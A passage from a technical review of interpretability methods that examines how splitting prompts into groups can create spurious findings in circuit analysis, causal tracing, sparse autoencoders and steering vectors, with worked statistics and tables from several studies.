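The team then split the prompts by type. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types had a pass rate above 64%, which corresponds to passing each test 80% of the time. That is the highest of six counts, one for each combination of model size and type of alteration, and the others range from 3 to 9. Each pass rate is also the maximum over all layers. Even so, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The types contain about 880 prompts on average, so the 25% pass rate expected by chance would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and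 64% is more than 25 standard errors above it. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but prompts of the same type share much of their wording, so the pass rates are less certain than this standard error suggests.

The 52 types were part of the dataset from the start, so nobody drew them to fit the results. But nothing predicted which types would do well, and the researchers found out by looking through them all. One type that passed the threshold in all six comparisons consists of prompts for the national anthem of a country described indirectly.

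A second study with a new dataset and other models found a much sharper contrast. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) wanted to exclude prompts that a model could answer without connecting two facts. For example, when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" only because her name often appears near it in the training data. The team therefore removed every prompt whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, as well as prompts that the model could still answer with the person's name removed. For the rest, they counted how often a model that got both single facts right also got the combined question right without writing out the intermediate step.

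Of the 41 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, the best two were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which succeeded on 8.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o, which succeeded on 7.6%. Success rates varied greatly with the bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

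The overall score mostly reflects the composition of the dataset. Questions with a year in the middle make up 96% of it because the filter removed most of the others. With equal weight on country and year questions, both models would have scored about 45%.

The country questions and the year questions differ in more than the kind of bridge entity. Of the 166 country questions, 138 ask about the country where a university is located, and 123 ask for a national anthem. Nearly three quarters of the year questions ask for the winner of a prize. The data therefore fit the claim that models can connect two facts through a country, but they also fit a narrower rule about anthems.

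Two further results make it less likely that the year questions are simply too hard. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of all the questions correctly, and scores differed much less between countries and years. The team also took activations from Mistral 7B at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted them into other prompts to see whether the model would output "1984". The model output the intermediate answer more often when that answer was a country than when it was a year. This would be expected if the model usually completes the first reasoning step for countries but often fails to for years. The team speculates that the difference arises because facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

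### Recall, shortcuts and guesses in causal tracing

Researchers use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model stores facts. They corrupt the model's representation of a name in the prompt, restore the original activations at one position and layer at a time, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. In a study of GPT-2 XL, researchers averaged the results over 1,209 facts that the model completed correctly. The average pointed to the middle-layer MLPs (blocks that process each position in the text separately) at the last word of the name. The researchers inferred that the model recalls facts in these MLPs.

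But a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 1,209 facts and found 510 where the model probably relied on such a shortcut and 365 that were too obscure for it to have memorized. Depending on how much these two groups overlap, 42% to 72% of the sample was doubtful evidence about recall.

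The team built new datasets with four separate groups of prompts. The numbers below are for GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Which prompts belong to it | Prompts | MLPs that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known facts, answered correctly and consistently, with no sign of a shortcut | 1,322 | Middle layers |
| Heuristics | Consistent answers about invented people | 8,352 | Late layers, last position of the prompt |
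| Guesswork | Answers of the right kind that change when the wording changes | 3,282 | Late layers, last position of the prompt |
| Generic text | Ordinary Wikipedia sentences with no fact to fill in | 1,000 | Middle layers |

So the old conclusion still holds for exact recall, but an average over all correct answers mixes it with a different pattern. The split is based on the model's predictions under different wordings, the subject's Wikipedia views, and tests for typical biases, such as guessing a nationality from a name. It does not depend on the tracing results. However, the team chose some cutoffs by inspecting examples. For instance, an answer counts as consistent if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question.

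The groups also differ in ways unrelated to the mechanism. The heuristics group uses invented people and the recall group uses well-known subjects, so part of the difference may come from how the model processes an unfamiliar name. Comparing famous and obscure real people would address this. The recall group is also smaller than it looks, because its 1,322 prompts are rewordings of only 191 facts.

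The generic sentences help check the interpretation, because if the middle layers stand out even when there is no fact to complete, their activity alone can't be a sign of fact recall. Saynova and colleagues also used a second method, which follows how information moves between positions in the text, and it gave contrasting results for the recall prompts and the generic sentences. The second study by Yang and colleagues, which appeared a month later, addresses a similar problem by dropping questions that a model can answer without the person's name.

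### Sparse-autoencoder features with gaps

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, usually called features or latents, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as "this word starts with S".

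A feature that seems to detect words starting with S may activate on almost all of them but not on a few, such as "short". *A is for Absorption* (2024) attributes such gaps to feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of the general one on particular words.

This happens because training penalizes the use of many features. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An autoencoder could represent it with two features, each with a strength of 1. If the penalty is the sum of the strengths, as in many designs, it is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2, would reconstruct the activation just as accurately with a penalty of only about 1.41. Training therefore favors a "short" feature that already contains "starts with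 S", and the general feature no longer needs to respond to that word.

Suppose the general feature responds to 92 of 100 words that start with S. A researcher who drops the eight exceptions gets a perfect detector, but only because they chose which words to drop by looking at the outcome. The absorption account is more than a list of exceptions because it makes predictions about the eight words that don't follow from the general feature's failure to respond. On each of them, another feature should be active, and its direction should overlap with the direction for "starts with S". Removing that feature should also make it harder for the model to name the word's first letter.

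In this case, the model may represent the first letter of "short" the same way as that of any other word, and the exceptions come from the autoencoder that researchers use to read the activations. The exceptions depend on which features the autoencoder learned, so a list from one autoencoder may not hold for another, even on the same model.

### Steering vectors that work in reverse

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. They find it by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of examples, where one example shows a behavior, such as agreeing with the user, and the other doesn't. Adding this average while the model runs should make the behavior more likely.

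*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to measure the effect of steering on each example separately. The experiments tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat on questions with two answer choices, such as A and B. Even for a single behavior, the effect varied widely from input to input, and for a substantial share of inputs the vector made the behavior less likely.

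One cause is the label on the answer. A vector may push the model towards the letter A as well as towards the intended behavior. Suppose it raises the logit difference by 0.2 in favor of the behavior and by 0.5 in favor of A. The total effect is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 when A is the answer that shows the behavior, and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 when B is. The average over a balanced set of questions is 0.2, but the vector works in reverse on half of them, even though its influence on the behavior itself is the same on every question. As with the truth probes, one component keeps its sign and the other flips.

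A researcher who split these questions by letter would find a strong, clean effect in one half. It would be wrong to report that half as the cases where steering works, because most of the 0.7 is a preference for a letter. The weak average over both halves is the better estimate of the effect on behavior.

The position of the answers is fixed before the model runs and is unrelated to the behavior, so it is a reasonable property to test in advance. But it explains only part of the scatter in the real data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that reviews these results, reports that the preference for certain answer tokens appears even when the training data are balanced, even though balancing should cancel it. The 2024 study also found that simple changes to data preparation did not solve the problem.

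Some behaviors are also easier to steer than others. The ranking was similar in both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. Steering carried over to new prompts best when the model already tended to show the behavior without steering. Keeping only the behaviors with reliable results would therefore tend to select those that need steering least.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for constructing steering vectors. All seven had a positive effect on average but high variance, and many examples moved in the wrong direction. No type was clearly better than the others. Two geometric measurements helped predict how well steering would work. Steering was more effective when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions,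 and when activations with and without the behavior were further apart.

Researchers can take both measurements from the training examples before they steer anything, so a rule based on them doesn't need to use the outcome. However, the measurements describe a whole dataset, so they can help a researcher decide which behaviors to try but not identify which questions the vector will backfire on. The letter is still more useful for that, though much of the variation between questions remains unexplained.

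### What made a split convincing

Someone could have proposed the split by negation before seeing any results, because a truth detector should work on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as well as on the original sentence. The same is true of the split by answer letter, because a change in behavior shouldn't depend on how the options are labeled. There was no similar reason to single out any of the 52 types of two-hop prompt in advance, so their results couldn't support a claim about countries and years until the second study tested new questions and models. It is still unclear whether countries or anthems matter.

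An explanation is also more convincing if it makes a specific prediction about the rest of the data. "The effect is absent elsewhere" is a weak prediction, because too little data or a poor measurement would give the same result. The formula for truth probes predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will give reversed answers wherever t_P is larger than t_G, and reversed answers are hard to get by accident. Absorption predicts that another feature will be active on every missed word. For the two-hop questions, the high scores with written reasoning show that the models could answer the year questions when they were able to write down the year.

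The strongest support came from experiments that the original split made possible. Poulis and colleagues measured the two truth directions at every layer and found that their relative size changed along with the probes' success on negated statements. Yang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside a model and found it more often in the group with the higher scores. For steering vectors, the corresponding experiment went against the simple explanation that the answer letters caused all of the reversals, because balancing the letters in the training data did not remove the problem.

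Saynova and colleagues' split is harder to judge by these standards. They had a good reason for it and did not use the tracing results to define it, but their prompts for recall and for heuristics came from different sources. Repeating the tracing with prompts about real people who differ only in how well known they are would show whether the late-layer pattern comes from the heuristics or from the invented names.

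## Experiments that split a task into groups of prompts

In the case studies, nobody knew beforehand which prompts the model handled differently, so there was no known correct split to compare results with. Rai and colleagues created one by mixing two unrelated tasks in a single dataset. They then looked for groups within single tasks, where the correct split is again unknown.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

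One task was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, where the model has to match objects to their containers. For example, if a prompt has medicine in box D and a rose in box C and ends with "Box D contains the", the next word should be "medicine".

The team used 600 prompts to find each circuit. They estimated how much every connection in the model contributed to the answer on each prompt, averaged these estimates over all the prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

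| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both tasks. It is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

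High faithfulness on a whole dataset is therefore no evidence that the model uses a single mechanism throughout. Scoring the mixed circuit separately on each task wouldn't reveal different mechanisms either, because both scores are good. Researchers can see the difference only by finding a circuit for each group and testing it on the other group's prompts.

The result held for all ten pairs of tasks the team tried with this method, across three models. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. With a cruder way of estimating the contributions, two of nine pairs behaved differently. In one of them, again addition and entity binding in Llama, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it had largely dropped entity binding. Rai and colleagues conclude that mixing can happen without affecting faithfulness, but doesn't always happen.

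A circuit can capture how a model handles a group of prompts even when that group makes up less than half of the dataset. One experiment in GPT-2 small mixed indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with prompts from another task. The circuit found on the mixed data reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score when IOI made up 30% of the data, and matched it at 40%.

### Swapping circuits between versions of one task

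To look for different mechanisms within a task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks. They paired versions that differ in one respect, such as whether an IOI prompt has two names or three, or whether it uses real names or "Person X" and "Person Y". They then found a circuit for each version and tested it on the other version in the pair.

A circuit found on version A transfers to version B if it does about as well there as B's own circuit. The shortfall is

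(score of B's circuit on B) − (score of A's circuit on B)

and the transfer fails if this is larger than a noise floor. To set the floor, the team drew two random resamples of a version's 200 test prompts and compared the same circuit's faithfulness on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the difference that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. It was typically about 0.06.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
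|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The pairs are also not independent. Eight of the entity-binding versions differ only in which of eight objects the prompt asks about. Their circuits form 28 pairs in each model, and each circuit is in seven of those pairs, so one poor circuit could cause seven failures.

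These positions also gave one of the largest shortfalls. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the eighth-object circuit scored 0.93 on its own prompts, while the first-object circuit scored 0.27 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but its full results give 0.80.) The first-object circuit still scored 0.68 on prompts about the seventh object, so its score fell sharply between the seventh object and the eighth. Most of the other circuits also did much worse on the eighth object than on the seventh, and all three entity-binding pairs in which neither circuit transferred involve the eighth object. Transfer may therefore depend on whether an object comes last rather than on how far apart the two objects are.

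One-way transfer is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or two different mechanisms may partly overlap. A third possibility is that one of the circuits is worse. The two name orders in IOI are a good example.

| Model and method | Circuit found on | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, estimated contributions | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
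| | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, patching each connection | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, estimated contributions | ABBA | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | BABA | 1.01 | 0.99 |

In all three cases, only the BABA circuit transfers. But Llama's ABBA circuit scores 0.85 on both name orders, and it counts as failing to transfer only because the BABA circuit scores higher on both. Patching each connection in GPT-2 small gives much better evidence of a real difference, because the ABBA circuit's score falls from 0.87 on ABBA prompts to 0.54 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit does well on both, so it may contain everything needed for ABBA prompts and something more.

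The test also treats any high score as a success, even though a faithful circuit should score 1. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-object circuit scored 1.11. This counts as a transfer, although the eight-object circuit's preference for the right answer was almost twice as strong as the model's. In one of the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the eighth-object circuit scored 0.96 on prompts about the third object, and the third-object circuit scored 1.08. The 0.96 counts as a failure even though it is closer to 1. In another of the seven pairs, one of the two shortfalls was barely above the noise floor.

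The most convincing of the seven are the three that compare real names with letters, because the same comparison failed in both directions in all three models. The shortfalls ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. When the team patched each connection in GPT-2 small instead of estimating its contribution, the two shortfalls were almost equal, at 0.28 and 0.29. However, the letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", so they differ from the real-name prompts in both the last word and the kind of answer. Prompts with "Person Mary" and "Person John" would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the letters.

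### Grouping prompts without labels

The swaps require a researcher to think of the right versions in advance. Rai and colleagues also tried to find groups automatically from the connections that matter on each prompt:

1. For every prompt, estimate the contribution of every connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and Llama about a million.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. This turns each prompt into a long list of yes-or-no entries, one per connection.
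3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Find a separate circuit for each group in the usual way.

The researcher has to choose the number of groups. For mixtures of tasks, the team chose it with a rule that compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in random data. Within a single task, this rule split the prompts too finely, typically into ten groups when there were only two or three versions. So the team set the number of groups to the number of versions, which a researcher with an unlabeled dataset wouldn't know.

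They checked the groups in three ways. First, they compared them with the known tasks and versions, which the algorithm had not seen. On the mixtures of tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. On the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, all the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with about 50% for random groups.

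Second, they tested each group's circuit on held-out prompts. They sorted these prompts by their known version instead of clustering them again, which avoids testing clusters on the measurements that formed them. Third, they split the same data at random into groups of the same sizes, found a circuit for each, and ran the same test. The random split is a necessary comparison because circuits from different samples always differ somewhat, even if the groups are arbitrary.

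The results within tasks looked weaker when compared with a random split. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits from the clusters clearly worked on different versions of the prompts, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. But the random groups also showed a boundary between versions in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups at producing circuits that worked on different prompts. The method therefore works well when the mechanisms differ as much as those for two separate tasks, and sometimes when they differ within a task, but it can't yet find subtle differences reliably.

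For each held-out prompt, Rai and colleagues took the highest score from any of the circuits, then averaged these scores. This average goes up with more circuits even if the groups are meaningless, which is why the random comparison is needed. They used the average only to check that the circuits together covered the data.

### When the scatter comes from the ratio

Before looking for groups, a researcher needs to know whether the erratic scores reflect the circuit or only the small denominators described earlier. If a circuit's effect, measured from the baseline, is always 0.3 less than the full model's, its faithfulness still varies widely when the full model's effect is close to zero on some prompts.

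| Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −2 |

The circuit misses the model's behavior by the same amount on every prompt. A researcher who kept only the prompts with an effect of at least 1 would still report a faithful circuit, and might conclude that the model uses another mechanism on the rest.

Wu and colleagues, who traced the extreme scores to small denominators, also tested whether the scores varied because a circuit based on an average over many prompts suits some of them better than others. When they identified a separate circuit for each prompt, the scores still varied greatly, so averaging over different mechanisms was not the main cause.

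A single prompt's score can also change erratically with circuit size. On one prompt, faithfulness differed from 1 by only 0.27 with 31 connections, but by about 80 with more connections. A prompt could therefore move from the "clean" group to the "noisy" one just because the researcher chose a larger circuit.

Small denominators are only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when the model responds more weakly, the most important connections lose much of their contribution, while the many minor ones change less. Suppose the important connections contribute 2.7 on one prompt and the minor ones 0.3. On a prompt from the same template that gets a weaker response, they might contribute 0.5 and 0.2. A circuit made of the important connections then captures 90% of the effect on the first prompt but only 71% on the second. The circuit does explain less of the model's response to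 the second prompt, but the model may use the same mechanism on both.

Rai and colleagues encountered the denominator problem when they tried to compare boxes labeled with letters and boxes labeled with colors in Qwen. On the color prompts, the full model scored hardly better than the baseline. The circuit from the letter prompts had a faithfulness of 2.49 on the color prompts, but the noise floor was about 1.22, so no realistic shortfall could have exceeded the noise floor. Without the noise floor, 2.49 might have looked like a striking difference between letters and colors. They left this pair out, which reduced the number of pairs from 137 to 136.

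### Circuits that look different but work alike

Other studies compare which connections the circuits contain. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared connections.

Wu and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. By this measure, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. In one case, they tried to use one prompt's circuit to push the model towards plural verbs on another prompt, but the model moved towards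 singular verbs instead.

Unlike that case, low overlap between circuits is not evidence that they work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections also behave differently. They used a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They kept this rule the same but varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control with a natural mix of words. In each of five Pythia models, they found three circuits per condition from separate samples, 75 in total.

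The circuits differed between bands, and the differences were statistically reliable. But most of the variation was also present within a band.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, the smallest | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-1.4b, the largest | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words shared little more than a third of their connections, but two circuits for rare words differed almost as much. The low overlap between the rare-word and common-word circuits is therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms.

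To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added the connections specific to one band and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, the improvement was 0.756 on the band the connections came from and 0.733 on the others. Connections that seemed specialized for rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all the full circuits' accuracy.

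The team attributes this to the model having several routes that can do the same job. The algorithm removes connections one at a time and keeps those that are still needed, so small differences in the prompts can affect which route remains.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on a task with two rules. Depending on the first word of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or give a memorized answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, separate tests confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads in the later layers and that the memorized answers depended on the MLPs there. The method found the difference in all six. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the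 connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

This control is an easy case, because the two rules use different kinds of components. The main experiment also leaves room for slight specialization. Connections specific to a band improved accuracy on that band by 0.016 to 0.029 more than on the others, a significant difference in all five models. The team attributes this difference to how they replaced activations outside the circuit, because it disappeared when they set those activations to zero. However, in the three largest models, setting them to zero left almost no improvement to compare (less than 0.005). When they used average activations instead, the advantage was about 0.07 in two of the models, larger than before but not significant.

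The same team repeated the main comparison on matching verbs to subjects, again varying only word frequency. Connections specific to one frequency band transferred well to the others. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result on a similar task, because they varied the sentence templates. Word frequency may make no difference to the mechanism even if sentence structure does.

When Rai and colleagues found two circuits from separate halves of the same version's prompts, the overlap was 0.58. Circuits for different versions overlapped almost as much if there was transfer between them, with a median of 0.55 for pairs with one-way transfer and 0.54 for pairs with transfer both ways. The median for the seven pairs without transfer was 0.45.

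### Telling a real group from an artifact

The experiments suggest three checks, which give different results depending on the cause of the contrast between groups.

| Check | Different mechanisms | Small denominators | Unstable circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the undivided gap between circuit and model | The contrast remains | The contrast shrinks or reverses | Little change |
| Find two circuits from separate samples of the same group | They work equally well on that group | Their scores may swing widely on prompts with weak effects | They may share few connections but work equally well |
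| Swap circuits between groups | Each does clearly worse on the other group | Scores on the weak group are erratic for both circuits | Both do about as well as before |

When a circuit found on one group of prompts is tested on the other group, its score should be compared with the score of the other group's own circuit and with its score on the prompts it came from. The first comparison accounts for one group being harder than the other. The second shows whether the circuit works equally well on both groups, as Llama's ABBA circuit did on both name orders.

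Franco and colleagues' two clusters of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small pass part of this test. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco's team did not check whether circuits from one cluster worked on prompts from the other. The swaps between name orders are a version of that check, and the ABBA circuit failed on BABA prompts when Rai and colleagues patched each connection. The BABA circuit, however, worked on both orders. Their clustering, which used a different tracing method, also separated GPT-2 small's prompts roughly by name order, but it put the two orders together in Llama and Qwen. The split therefore seems to be real in GPT-2 small, but there is no good evidence for it in the two larger models.

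A circuit's failures on some prompts are weaker evidence of a second mechanism than a swap is. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* found that the published IOI circuit fails systematically on certain ordinary inputs. The model may use another mechanism on those inputs, or the circuit may be missing a part that the model uses on every prompt but relies on more for the failing ones. Finding a new circuit on the failing prompts and testing it on the others would help distinguish these explanations. If the new circuit works on both groups, the original was probably incomplete.

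Even a group that passes these checks may share much of its mechanism with the rest of the data. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for real names scored 0.62 on letter prompts, while the letter circuit scored 0.90. The name circuit therefore lacks something required for letter prompts, but it still reproduces more than half of the model's behavior on them. These results fit a model that uses some different parts for letters better than one that has a separate mechanism for them. In the experiment with two rules, by contrast, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

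## Restricting to the prompts a model answers correctly

Many interpretability studies first discard the prompts the model gets wrong, because a mechanism for a task is hard to find where the model fails at that task. But this filter can change what the remaining prompts seem to show.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the filter in the causal tracing study that Saynova and colleagues later re-examined. They had GPT-2 XL continue sentences about known facts and kept the texts in which it named the right answer before any other capitalized word. In a random sample of 1,000 such texts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% when the name in the prompt was corrupted. Causal tracing would have nothing to restore on prompts where the model already gives the right answer almost no probability.

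The filter checks only the answer, so it also keeps prompts the model answered by shortcut or guess. In one of Meng and colleagues' example traces, the model seems to guess from the word "performing" that a person plays the piano. Saynova and colleagues tested how averaging treats such cases by mixing 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The averaged trace looked much like the original result, even though two thirds of the prompts did not show that pattern when traced separately. They suggest the recall prompts may dominate the average because the model is more confident on them. They don't claim this proves the original sample was a similar mixture.

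### Two independent routes that look linked

The filter can also create a relationship between parts of a model that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, A and B. Each works on half of the prompts, independently of the other, and the model is right if at least one of them works. These are the expected results for 400 prompts:

| | B works | B fails |
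|---|---|---|
| A works | 100 right | 100 right |
| A fails | 100 right | 100 wrong |

Keeping only the correct answers removes the bottom right cell. Route A works on 200 of the remaining 300 prompts, or two thirds instead of half. It works every time B fails, but only half the time when B works. The correlation between the routes falls from 0 to −0.5, and a researcher could easily but mistakenly conclude that A is a backup that takes over when B fails. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox.

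The IOI circuit does contain real backups, heads that copy the right name when researchers disable the main name movers. The evidence for them comes from an intervention, which is also the way to test whether the two routes are independent. If they are, disabling B will leave A's activity unchanged on every prompt.

The false correlation is stronger on harder tasks. If each route works with probability *p*, the correlation among correctly answered prompts is −(1 − *p*). When each route works 90% of the time, the model is right on 99% of prompts and the correlation is −0.1. When each works 20% of the time, the model is right on 36% of prompts and the correlation is −0.8.

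A filter that discards only 1% of the data can hide an important component. Suppose a head pushes the model towards the wrong name on 2% of prompts, causing an error on half of them, and the model makes no other mistakes. The head causes every error, but among the prompts the model answers correctly, it is active on only one in 99 and never changes the answer.

### Scoring circuits on the model's mistakes

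Worst-case tests had already found inputs on which published circuits fail. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits do particularly badly on prompts the model gets wrong. For each prompt, they compared the answers that the circuit and the model preferred from a fixed list of candidates. They then calculated how often the two agreed, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit agrees only if it gives the same wrong answer.

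They used IOI; Docstring, a task in which a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation; and six combinations of models and tasks from a public benchmark. The benchmark tasks were subtraction and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC-Easy and the harder ARC-Challenge.

On IOI, GPT-2 small made 884 errors in 100,000 test prompts. The table shows how four circuits performed when the team replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations. The first is the published circuit, and the others come from automated methods.

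| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement on correct prompts | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

IOI has only two candidate answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name. The published circuit is therefore slightly more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain (about 99.4% against 99.1%). It agrees with the model on almost 99% of all prompts because the model's errors are too rare to affect the total. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model even more often, without reproducing any of its errors.

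The automated methods selected circuits to match the model's full output, even on prompts it got wrong, but errors made up only 1% of the prompts used to find the circuits. To test whether this scarcity was the problem, Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half of the total weight when running ACDC. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on prompts the model answered correctly. With this weighting, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more of the model's errors on the 100,000 test prompts, but about 7,600 fewer of its correct answers.

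The rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appeared where errors were common. Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the ARC-Challenge questions used to find its circuit. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors.

The size of the gap also depends on the circuit and on which activations replace the rest of the model. When the replacement activations came from individual prompts instead of averages, the published IOI circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on correct prompts fell to about 91%. On Docstring, the EAP-IG circuit with average activations reproduced a slightly larger share of errors (69.4%) than of correct answers (65.6%).

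### Mistakes and close calls

When a model makes a mistake, its preferred answer is often barely ahead of the next one. Any small difference between circuit and model can reverse such a narrow lead, whether or not the model was right. These results may therefore reflect how narrow the leads are, even if circuits don't explain a model's successes any better than its failures.

Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct answer whose margin, the gap between the two highest logits, was within 0.1 of the error's margin. They dropped errors that had no such match. The last column below shows agreement on the matched errors for IOI and Docstring.

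| Circuit | All correct prompts | Correct prompts with matched margins | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

For Llama, the gap disappears when correct answers are matched to errors by how close they were. The circuit reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of those that were as close as the errors, compared with 54.9% of the errors. This 8.2-point difference in favor of errors is not meaningful, because the test set contained only 122 errors and the difference has a standard error of at least 6 percentage points. The circuit is better described as reproducing Llama's confident answers and being unreliable on close ones, whether right or wrong.

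Restricting a study to prompts the model answers correctly also removes many prompts on which it was nearly undecided between answers. If a circuit scores 80% on the remaining prompts, that score partly reflects how confident the model was on them. The same circuit would score lower on harder questions that the model also answered correctly.

Matching margins did not remove the gap everywhere. Gemma's circuits for ARC-Easy still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at three sizes, and every IOI circuit still did much better on correct prompts. For subtraction, the check has little value because only 20 of the 56 errors had a suitable partner.

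### Restoring the missing heads

The IOI gap could still have a simple cause. Suppose a circuit leaves out something that always shifts the model towards the wrong name, so the circuit's logit difference is always 0.5 higher than the model's. If the model answers correctly with a difference of 0.3, the circuit's difference is 0.8 and it also answers correctly, but if the model errs with a difference of −0.3, the circuit's is 0.2 and it gives the right name. The circuit would then fail to reproduce the model's close errors but would reproduce equally close correct answers, and subtracting 0.5 from its logit difference would fix the problem.

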